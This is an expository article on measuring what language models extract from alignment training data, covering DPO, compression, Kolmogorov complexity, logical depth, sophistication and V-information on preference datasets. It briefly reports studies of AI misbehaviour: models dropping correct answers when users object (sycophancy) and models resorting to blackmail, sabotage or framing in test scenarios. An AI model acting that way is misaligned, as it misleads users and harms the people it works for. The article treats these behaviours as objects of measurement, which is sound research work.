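# Measuring what bounded learners can extract from alignment training data

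## What alignment data is and how information in it is counted

Alignment data are the examples developers use to shape a language model's behaviour after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, in the style of the web pages and books it learned from. To turn it into an assistant that answers questions, declines certain requests and handles contested subjects in a certain way, developers train it further, mainly on demonstrations and preference pairs. A demonstration is a prompt with an example response to imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. Either kind can teach a model values, meaning stable tendencies to put one consideration above another when the two conflict, such as candour above tact.

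Nobody can yet tell by inspecting an alignment dataset how much of a value a model will learn from it. Counting the examples is easy, and engineers have been able to count information in bits since Claude Shannon's work in 1948. But the classical counts assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A language model in training is a bounded learner, which means it has limited computation, can represent only some functions and sees limited data. Several newer theories offer ways to count information relative to such a learner, but whether those counts have any bearing on values is an open question.

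### How demonstrations and preference pairs train a model

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs in the open Dolci datasets, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models, and 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback, another common open dataset. Language models produced much of this material. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 125,000 of the Dolci pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so the label records only which model wrote each response, not anyone's preference. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations of several turns.

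Training on demonstrations, or supervised fine-tuning, is plain imitation. The model, written $\pi_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its adjustable weights, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, and training lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

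averaged over the dataset. Each token adds its own term. A comma and the word that turns an answer into a refusal enter the sum on the same footing, an early sign that the size of a loss and the importance of whatever causes it can come apart.

Imitation has no use for a rejected response, so preference pairs need another objective. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and that one response beats another with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The older method was to fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both steps. Their loss, known as the DPO loss,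 rests on a ratio: the model's probability for a response, divided by the probability that a reference model gives the same response,

$$\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

For a single pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Each log ratio measures how much more or less probable training has made a response, and $\beta$ times the log ratio serves as that response's reward. The constant $\beta$ also controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two rewards into the model's probability that the chosen response is preferred.

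At the first step the model and the copy are identical, so both log ratios are zero and that probability is one half. If training then makes the chosen response a thousand times more probable and the rejected one a thousand times less probable, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the difference becomes $0.1 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 1.38$ and the probability rises to 0.8. Factors of a thousand are modest for texts of several hundred tokens. The gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs the model still orders wrongly.

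The same text can hurt a model under one of these objectives and help it under the other. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute's models, further supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The report conjectures that the chosen responses were weaker than what the model had already seen, so imitating them no longer helped, but the contrast with a worse response was still useful. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning and code, not values, but the result still matters for any count of information, because what a model gets from a text depends on the training procedure as well as the text.

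### Loss as a code length

Both losses are negative logarithms of a probability, so they can also be read as message lengths. Suppose a sender transmits the labels of a preference dataset to a receiver who already has the prompts and responses, and both have the same predictor. If the predictor gives the actual label probability $p$, an efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for that label. A label with probability 0.8 takes 0.32 bits, while the opposite label would take 2.32 bits. If the predictor gives both labels probability 0.5, either one takes 1 bit.

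A label can take a fraction of a bit because the code covers the whole sequence at once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, arithmetic coding, in detail. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the possible labels. The sender keeps the piece for the actual label, divides that piece for the next label, and so on. If each of ten actual labels had a predicted probability of 0.8, the final interval has width $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. Specifying a number inside an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits, here 3.2. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) bounds the overhead at 2 bits for the entire sequence. Training that lowers the log loss therefore shortens the message.

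When information is measured by compression, the count has to leave something out. Delétang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the figure becomes 1,408.9% if the model's own weights count as part of the message. For fine-tuning, there is a natural way to avoid counting the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives sender and receiver identical copies of the model as it stands before fine-tuning, and counts only the information needed to send the new labels.

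The amount of information counted also depends heavily on what is treated as the label. A 300-token demonstration contains 300 bits at an average of 1 bit per token, while the label on a preference pair contains at most 1 bit. The labels on all 259,922 Dolci pairs therefore contain at most 32 kilobytes. This figure excludes the text of the responses, even though the DPO gradient depends on that text.

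### Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity

Shannon's entropy is the average code length when the predictor is perfect, that is, when it knows the true probabilities:

$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}.$$

No code for $Y$ has an average length below the entropy $H(Y)$. If the receiver also sees some input $X$, this minimum falls to the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, and the reduction is the mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$.

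If $Y$ is the label on a preference pair and $X$ is the prompt with its two responses, then $H(Y)$ is 1 bit when the order of the responses is shuffled. If the best possible predictor is 80% sure every time and right 80% of the time, then $H(Y \mid X) = 0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 = 0.72$ bits. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits per label, or about 72,000 bits (9 kilobytes) over a set the size of Dolci's. Real labels are roughly this noisy. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and three other common sets.

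Entropy belongs to a source, though, and a dataset is a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, bring out the difference with a source that can emit only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is as long and intricate as a novel. For the individual object the corresponding measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes a fixed universal computer $U$ print the string $x$ and halt:

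$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant. No algorithm computes $K$ in general, and in practice a compressor gives only an upper bound. Still, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of a source's output is close to the source's entropy.

Neither concerns meaning. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi reproduce, Shannon set aside the "semantic aspects of communication" as irrelevant to the engineering problem. This is a reason for caution when trying to learn which values a dataset teaches. Limits on computation add a separate problem.

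### Preference labels under an unknown key

Suppose a developer encrypts the labels in the example above by stretching a secret 128-bit key into a long random-looking string and flipping every label where the string has a 1. Anyone with the key can reverse this. The original labels shared at least 72,000 bits of Shannon information with the responses, and encryption removes at most 128 of them. The Kolmogorov complexity of the labels, given the responses, also changes by at most 128 bits plus a constant. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the information by trying all $2^{128}$ keys and keeping the one under which the labels fit the responses 80% of the time.

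No feasible learner can do that. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove the relevant result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short key into a string that no polynomial-time procedure can tell from coin flips. To an observer with polynomial time, such a string has almost the maximum of unpredictable content and next to no structure. Labels flipped by such a string look like coin flips too. A language model that trains on them will still pay about 1 bit for each new label after 200,000 examples, and it will have learned nothing of the preferences behind them. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.)

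Under the data processing inequality in Shannon's theory, no computation on $X$ can raise its mutual information with $Y$. Yet when $X$ is encrypted, decrypting it can make $Y$ easier to predict. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) concluded that the inequality suits communication channels but is misleading in machine learning. They proposed predictive V-information, which counts only the information that predictors from a chosen family can use.

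Encrypted labels, which developers do not use, are an extreme case of a common situation. A dataset can contain a regularity that a particular model cannot learn because finding it would take more computation or more examples than the training run supplies.

### What the learner extracts, and how much of it concerns values

The information in the data is everything an observer with unlimited computation could find in it. The extracted information is what a given starting model learns from the data under a given training procedure. As the encrypted labels show, this can be zero even when the data contain a lot of information. Only some of the extracted information concerns values. A model trained on helpful, honest responses also learns their length, their frequent use of numbered lists and a good deal about Python, all of which shortens the encoding of the data.

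The newer theories are not presented as ways to isolate information about values. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the structure that a time-limited observer can extract, and they state that the definition does not depend on whether that structure is relevant to any particular task. Donoway and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "information absorbed" they mean predictive compression, not information at the level of meaning.

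In experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the volume of training data was a poor guide to how much a model's conduct changed. For *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, 30 million tokens in all, in which an assistant declines an unethical shortcut. They tested it on scenarios of the same type, with openings for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, it fell to about 3%, and with some 85 million tokens of such data to about 1%. Training on just 3 million tokens in which the assistant instead advises a user who faces a dilemma worked as well as the 85 million. Nobody measured extracted bits in these runs, so it is unknown whether they would have been a better guide.

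A result from Blank and colleagues is harder to explain by counting information alone. They measured sycophantic agreement, the share of cases in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. After DPO on pairs where Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, a student model's rate was 35%. With the same texts but the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%. Reversing every label doesn't change the entropy, and it changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant.

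### A test for value transmission

Value transmission can be defined as a lasting change, caused by training data, in how a model makes value-laden choices on prompts unlike those in its training. To measure it, researchers can give the model the same set of new value-laden prompts before and after training and compare its choices.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure how a model's stances change during training, using 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics. They call a prompt value-laden if it calls for a normative judgment. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" qualifies, but a request for the current immigration rate does not. They sample five responses to each question, and GPT-4o assigns each response probabilities of supporting, opposing or staying neutral on the topic. They define drift as the change in a stance's average probability between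 two points in training. After supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset for teaching general instruction-following, the average probability of support in Llama-3-3B's responses on immigration had risen by 0.15.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instead make models choose between conflicting values. Each scenario offers two actions, each consistent with a different value. If a model chooses the action consistent with a given value at rate $a$ before training and $a'$ after, the score is $(a'-a)/(1-a)$ for a rise and $(a'-a)/a$ for a fall. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, half of the possible gain, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5. To keep other influences out, they first train each model on 19,748 demonstrations from which they have removed anything relevant to the values under study, then begin preference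 training.

Test prompts must differ from the training data because a model can improve on prompts like those it trained on without improving more generally. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios built like their evaluation lowered the measured misconduct but did not improve the model on held-out audits. The change must also be lasting. They tested this by continuing with reinforcement learning, and the gains from documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have, persisted.

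Such tests are expensive, and they detect only the values someone thought to ask about. A count in bits is appealing largely because it doesn't require a list of values. Can any measure of the information a bounded learner extracts from alignment data serve as a proxy for the part that changes its values?

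## Logical depth and sophistication

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random data such as coin flips, which contain nothing to learn, so it cannot by itself measure how much of a dataset is worth learning. Two measures from the 1980s were meant to exclude this randomness. Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett published in 1988, is the time a computer needs to produce a string from a nearly shortest description. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel defined at about the same time, is the length of the part of that description that states the string's regularities. Both assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and neither was designed for machine learning, but the newer measures are partly based on them.

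### Depth as running time

Bennett treats a program that prints a string as an explanation of the string. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, its running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) gives the example of a DNA molecule, which is small but contains evidence of a very long history.

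The running time of the single shortest program is fragile, because a program a few bits longer may finish far sooner. The definition therefore allows some slack. In the simple form that Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use, the depth of $x$ is

$$\text{depth}_c(x) = \min\{\text{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

The significance level $c$ is the number of bits by which a program may exceed the length of the shortest program and still count. Bennett's own version reverses the condition, calling a string $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than $d$ steps can be compressed by at least $s$ bits. Each of those bits is an ad hoc assumption needed to explain the string with a faster program.

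Some fragility remains despite the slack. In *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013) construct strings whose depth changes from incomputable to computable when the significance level rises by a single bit.

Bennett's version has one very useful property, the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. This is because a shallow string has a fast program that is almost incompressible. Attaching a short, fast converter to that program gives a fast, still almost incompressible program for the converted string, so the converted string is shallow too.

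A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million random bits are also shallow, because their shortest program contains the bits and copies them out. A standard example of a deep string is the table that records whether each program shorter than $n$ bits ever halts. The table has $2^n - 1$ entries but a complexity of only about $n$ bits, because it can be computed from the number of these programs that halt. The computation runs them all in parallel until that many have stopped, then marks the rest as never halting. The time this takes grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

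### Sophistication as the size of a model

Sophistication splits a description of $x$ into a model and whatever else is needed to pick out $x$. In the version of Mota and co-authors, which Finzi and colleagues take as their starting point, a model is a finite set $S$ that contains $x$, and $x$ must be a typical member of it:

$$\text{nsoph}_c(x) = \min_S\{K(S) : K(x \mid S) \ge \log_2|S| - c\}.$$

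The condition means that, given $S$, no description of $x$ is much shorter than its position in a list of the elements of $S$. The description of $S$ therefore already contains everything regular about $x$.

Koppel's version, as later authors simplified it for finite strings, uses a program $p$ as the model and a string $d$ as its input. The program must halt on every input and print $x$ when given $d$, and the total $|p| + |d|$ must be at most $K(x) + c$. The sophistication is the length of the shortest such $p$. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, explain that Koppel's requirement of a near-shortest total gives nearly the same number as requiring typicality. Effective complexity, Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's measure, also gives nearly the same number, but replaces the set with a probability distribution. The distribution's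 complexity plus its entropy must be close to $K(x)$, and $x$ must not be unusually improbable under it.

A string of a million zeros and a string of a million random bits both have sophistication close to zero, because in each case $S$ has a short description. For the zeros, $S$ can contain just that one string. For the random bits, $S$ can be the set of all million-bit strings.

Logical depth and sophistication differ on the output of a long computation. Since $\{x\}$ is always an allowed model, sophistication can never exceed $K(x)$ by more than a constant, so a short program's output has low sophistication however long the program runs. Aaronson and his co-authors show that the same almost always holds if the program makes random choices, because the model can be the set of all outputs about as probable as $x$, and with high probability $x$ is typical of that set. They studied a simulation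 of cream mixing into coffee, whose intermediate states look intricate but, by this argument, almost always have low sophistication.

### Principles, decisions and coin flips

Suppose a developer has a 300-word list of principles that compresses to 4,000 bits. A deterministic procedure applies the principles to a million cases and records a yes or no for each. For comparison, a separate file records a coin flip for each case.

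The scores depend on four assumptions. First, the procedure and the text of the cases are given, so they do not count toward program length, just as the starting model does not count in the fine-tuning codes of the previous section. Second, each decision takes $10^{14}$ steps, enough for a language model with 7 billion parameters to produce about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, at two operations per parameter per token. Third, the principles did not take a long computation to produce, whereas a list that distilled centuries of moral argument might itself be deep. Fourth, no program within 100,000 bits of the shortest gets all million decisions right in much less than the full $10^{20}$ steps. Nobody can prove this for a realistic procedure, and it would be false if the long deliberation followed some simple rule.

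| | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | about 4,000 bits | time to decompress a page | a few hundred bits at most |
| Decisions | at most about 4,000 bits | about $10^{20}$ steps | a few hundred bits at most |
| Coin flips | about 1,000,000 bits | time to copy the file | close to zero |

The decisions have such low complexity because anyone with the principles can rerun the procedure. They are deep because, by assumption, no description close to the shortest possible length produces them much faster. Printing them from a stored copy would take only a moment, but the copy takes up a million bits, over 990,000 more than necessary. The principles are shallow, although they determine the whole computation. Bennett calls such an object "ambitious" because it starts a long computation when used as input but contains no evidence that anyone has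 carried the computation out.

The decisions have low sophistication if the slack is a few hundred bits, although they would score perhaps 4,000 bits if the principles counted as their structure. Let $k$ be the complexity of the decisions, and let $S$ be the set of all million-bit strings that programs of at most $k$ bits print within $10^{20}$ steps. Describing $S$ takes a few hundred bits, enough for $k$, the step limit and a search loop. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ such programs, so specifying the decisions' position in a list of $S$ takes about $k$ bits. The total is within a few hundred bits of the minimum, so $S$ is an acceptable model. The measure then counts the principles as noise, because they are encoded in the position.

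The decisions in the example are deep and the coin flips are not, but nothing in the example is sophisticated. Strings with nearly the highest possible sophistication do exist, but according to Aaronson and his co-authors, the only known way to produce one is a diagonal argument, which constructs the string to avoid every simpler model.

### The busy beaver connection

Depth is in steps and sophistication is in bits, and the busy beaver function converts between them. It gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. Run backwards, it turns a running time into a program length:

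$$bb(n) = \min\{|p| : U(p) \text{ halts and } \text{time}(p) \ge n\}.$$

Antunes, Bauwens and their co-authors proved that $bb(\text{depth}_c(x))$ and $\text{soph}_c(x)$ are the same function of $c$, up to errors of order $\log|x|$ in the values and in $c$. In one direction, suppose that a model $p$ produces $x$ from an input $d$. A program hardly longer than $p$ can compute the longest time that $p$ takes on any input as long as $d$. This program always halts because $p$ does, and its result bounds the time needed to rebuild $x$. A string with a small model therefore has a running time that a small program can match. The proof of the converse builds models from lists of outputs, much like the set $S$ above, but divides the lists more carefully.

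The theorem explains why the decisions score low. A program of a few dozen bits can count to $10^{20}$, so the decisions have a depth of only a few dozen bits in busy beaver units. For their sophistication to reach 4,000 bits, their running time would have to be close to the longest of any halting 4,000-bit program, which is far beyond any physical computer. In effect, any computation that anybody could perform counts as trivial under this measure.

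### Computational depth

For any string there is a trade-off between running time and program length. Logical depth fixes the extra length and asks for the time. Computational depth, another measure from Luís Antunes and co-authors, fixes the time and asks for the extra length:

$$K^t(x) - K(x),$$

where $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2008), in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, derive the quantitative relation between the two.

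A time limit of $t = 10^{18}$ for the million decisions allows $10^{12}$ steps per case. That is enough for the 7-billion-parameter model to process about 70 tokens, so it can read a short case and answer, but not deliberate. If it does as well as the 80% predictor of the previous section, each label again takes 0.72 bits. If no other program that fast does better, $K^t$ is the 4,000 bits of the principles plus about 722,000 bits for the labels. Subtracting $K$ leaves a computational depth of about 722,000 bits. With $t$ somewhat above $10^{20}$, the depth falls to about zero. The coin flips have a depth of about zero at any time limit that allows copying them.

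This measure includes a bounded observer, but it measures the part of the regularity that the observer misses, so a dataset that a model learned easily would score low. A developer who wants to know what the model will extract needs a measure closer to the opposite.

The result also depends on the choice of $t$, and removing that choice makes the measure uninformative for cases like this one. *Relativized depth* (2021) gives the version for infinite sequences, where a sequence is deep only if the difference grows without bound for every computable time limit. Every sequence that a program can generate is then shallow, so the procedure's decisions would be shallow too if it went on deciding new cases forever.

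### Attempts to measure them

Like Kolmogorov complexity, these quantities are uncomputable. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) points out that choosing a computable time limit is essentially the same as choosing a computable upper bound on complexity, so an ordinary compressor can stand in for $K^t$. It cannot stand in for $K$, which computational depth also requires. Sophistication is harder to approximate because it requires searching over both models and ways of specifying $x$ given the model, and finding a shorter total description can disqualify the model that had seemed best. Bennett notes that one can prove, with exponential effort, that a string is logically deep, but never that it is shallow.

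Gregory Chaitin proved a further limit. Any sound formal system has a constant $L$ such that the system cannot prove $K(x) > L$ for any particular string $x$, although nearly all strings have a complexity above $L$. If it could, a program could search through all proofs, stop at the first one that establishes $K(x) > L$ for some $x$, and print that $x$. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number $L$, so for large $L$ it is shorter than $L$ bits, which contradicts the proof it found. Finzi and colleagues point out that proving a string has high sophistication would also prove that it has high complexity, so the limit applies to both. They put $L$ at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, so nobody could prove that an alignment dataset has even a kilobyte of sophistication.

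Aaronson and his co-authors suggested that time limits on both halves of the description might fix sophistication's two main faults, since the limited version is the only one anyone could hope to compute and their argument for low scores no longer applies to it. For Koppel's version, a time limit alone makes things worse. Suppose the model is a universal computer with a clock that stops it after $t$ steps. It is short, always halts, and needs only slightly more than $t$ steps. If its input is the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, the total length is $K^t(x)$ plus a small overhead. The clocked computer is therefore an acceptable model for every string, so every string has a sophistication close to zero. Epiplexity avoids this problem by also requiring the model to calculate, within the time limit, the probability of any string it is shown, which a clocked universal computer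 has no known fast way to do.

### Whether sophistication exists

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, doubt that any repair will work. They say sophistication, like Kolmogorov complexity, should barely depend on the programming language. Versions that use the length of the model's code directly fail this test badly. In the slides for their talk, *The problem of Sophistication*, they imagine a language that runs machine number $i$ only after reading $2^i$ zeros. Kolmogorov complexity barely changes, because a program can load an efficient interpreter once and then use it. But a model that took 400 bits in the original language would now need more storage than the observable universe has.

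Measuring the model by its own Kolmogorov complexity fixes this but introduces another problem. Only descriptions within $c$ bits of the shortest qualify, so changing a model's size by a constant can change whether it qualifies. Bloem and his co-authors prove that for some languages a universal computer always qualifies as the model, so sophistication never rises above a constant, while for others only the string itself qualifies, so sophistication equals Kolmogorov complexity. Most authors rule out universal computers by requiring models to halt on every input. In response, Bloem and his co-authors describe a universal computer that stops after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. This computer always halts, but for anything a real process could produce, it does the same thing as an unrestricted universal computer.

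These objections have partial replies. Antunes, Bauwens and their co-authors showed that the main versions of sophistication agree if $c$ may vary by an amount of order $\log|x|$, which makes the choice among them matter less. But they also found strings whose sophistication drops by three quarters of their length when $c$ rises by an amount of order $\log c$, and they concluded that sophistication is a function of $c$ and not a single number. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) likewise derives both measures from whole curves, one for model size and one for running time. Using a curve deals with the instability but not with the Ackermann-clocked computer, which is the more damaging objection for alignment data because no labelling process runs anywhere near long enough to escape it. Bloem and his co-authors go further and suggest that data may allow several equally good divisions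 into structure and noise, though they call their arguments informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

### What later measures kept

The two-part description is still useful if we specify which models are allowed. The division between structure and noise then depends on that choice. This is a defect in a theory of objective complexity but not in a theory of training, because a developer wants to know what counts as structure for a particular starting model and training procedure.

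Bennett's idea that stored computation has value also still applies. By the slow growth law, a recipient who has the principles but cannot run $10^{20}$ steps has no quick way to reproduce the decisions, so the decisions are worth having even though they add almost no Kolmogorov complexity. In Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training responses worked better when they included the ethical reasoning. This result fits Bennett's idea but does not test it, because the added reasoning also explicitly stated the considerations the model was meant to learn.

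Depth measures the work that went into a dataset, not what a learner can get out of it. A million bits from a hash function, each the result of $10^{14}$ steps of repeated scrambling, would presumably be as deep as the decisions, but a language model would learn nothing from them. Bennett's term "wise" comes closer to describing what a developer wants. An object is wise if it is deep and if a large and interesting family of other deep objects can be computed quickly from it. The table of halting programs is wise. Chaitin's number omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, encodes the same information in exponentially fewer bits, but extracting it takes so long that Bennett classes omega as shallow and even random.

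## Predictive V-information applied to preference data

Predictive V-information is how many fewer bits it takes to encode a label when the best predictor in a chosen set can see the input. Sophistication is uncomputable, but researchers can estimate V-information by fine-tuning a model twice, once with the input and once without, and they have done so for several preference datasets.

### Definitions

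Xu and colleagues represent a bounded observer by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, or a blank $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible label $y$. For preference data, $x$ is the prompt with its two responses, and $y$ records which response won. $\mathcal{V}$ might contain every predictor that a particular neural network can compute under some setting of its weights.

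A set of predictors is a predictive family if it satisfies optional ignorance. For any probabilities that some member can output, the set must also contain a member that outputs those same probabilities for every input and for the blank, so the observer can always ignore the input. Neural networks normally meet this condition if fine-tuning can change all their weights, because setting the right weights to zero makes the prediction constant.

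The V-entropy is the lowest average code length that the family can reach without the input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can reach with the input:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the V-entropy minus the conditional V-entropy. It is never negative, because a predictor that gains nothing from the input can ignore it. It is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and it equals Shannon's mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. For a family of linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it reduces to the variance that a linear regression explains, which is $R^2$ times the total variance. Enlarging the family never raises either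 entropy, but it can raise or lower the difference between them.

### How computation can add usable information

Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are in French and half in English. Each pair has one French and one English response in random order, and annotators always choose the response in the user's language. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only logistic regressions, which take a weighted sum of their inputs and convert it to a probability. They receive two yes-or-no inputs: whether the prompt is in French and whether the first response is. Neither input predicts the label by itself, and no weighted sum of the two can represent whether they match. The best member of $\mathcal{V}$ therefore gives a probability of 0.5 every time, so the V-information is zero.

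Suppose the learner also gets a third input, computed from the other two, that is 1 when the languages match and 0 when they differ. A logistic regression can put a large weight on this input and predict every label, so the V-information rises to 1 bit. The Shannon information was already 1 bit and, by the data processing inequality, could not rise. Decrypting a text has the same effect on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why learned features help in machine learning. The features a network computes from a photograph can't contain more Shannon information about its label than the pixels do, but a simple classifier can use them.

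The amount of usable information in a preference dataset depends on both the model and how the text is prepared.

### Estimating it from a finite dataset

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) set out the usual procedure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs and labels, and another on the same labels with every input blank. They estimate V-information as the second copy's average code length on held-out examples minus the first copy's. If training fails to find the best predictor that uses the input, the estimate will usually be too low.

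Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a related estimate, which uses the best fit on the sample itself. If the logarithm of every predicted probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the error on $N$ examples is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. For 44,000 preference pairs, with no probability below 1/16 and 90% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.09 bits. That is as much as some preference datasets contain in total, so the guarantee is of little practical help. Held-out averages are more precise. For a predictor that is right 70% of the time and always 70% sure, the standard error over 10,000 held-out pairs is about 0.006 bits.

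Overfitting distorts the V-information estimate before it affects accuracy. Ethayarajh et al. trained four models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other. After ten passes over the training data, the estimate was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had barely declined. The probability that the models assigned to correct labels had started to fall long before they began to predict wrong ones.

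### The score of a single pair

Ethayarajh and his co-authors also defined pointwise V-information, or PVI. Let $g$ be the best predictor without the input and $g'$ the best predictor with it. For one example,

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

For a preference pair in random order, the predictor without the text gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its log loss is 1 bit. If the predictor with the text gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8, its log loss is 0.32 bits and the PVI is 0.68. If it gives the recorded label only 0.2, its log loss is 2.32 bits and the PVI is −1.32. If the recorded label gets 0.8 in 80% of pairs and 0.2 in the rest, the average PVI is $0.8 \times 0.68 - 0.2 \times 1.32 = 0.28$ bits, the same as the mutual information in the first section's example.

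With two equally likely labels, a negative PVI means that the predictor gives a higher probability to the response that was not labelled as preferred. The higher that probability, the more negative the PVI.

An example's PVI also depends on the dataset it comes from. The short review "That was great!" may have one score among restaurant reviews and another among film reviews, because the best predictors for the two datasets differ. For the same reason, the average PVI of a subset is not the subset's V-information, which has to be measured by training new models on the subset.

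Preference researchers often need to know what the text adds once a model has some simpler feature, such as length. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the definition. For a feature $\Phi$ of the input, the conditional V-information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid \Phi) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \Phi) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \Phi, X).$$

One copy of the model sees only the feature, and the other sees the feature and the full text.

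### The Data Checklist study

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the earliest direct application of V-information to preference data. It proposes ten tests for a dataset, each a claim that some amount of V-information is above or below a tolerance of 0.01 bits. For example, a test might require that profanity alone not be enough to predict which of two responses people judged less harmful. Most tests used T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters, as the predictive family.

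They examined three collections:

- SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. The preferred comment is the one with more upvotes, subject to a rule about when each appeared.
- Anthropic's HH dataset, also called HH-RLHF, has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies.
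- UltraFeedback has about 64,000 pairs, with labels that come from GPT-4's scores.

One study of SHP measured how much of the usable information concerned length, defined as the difference in word count between the two responses. To remove this difference, the study repeated the shorter response until it was as long as the other.

| What T5-base could use on SHP | Bits per pair |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.117 |
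| Length difference alone | 0.066 |
| Full text, beyond the length difference | 0.069 |
| Text with lengths made equal | 0.031 |
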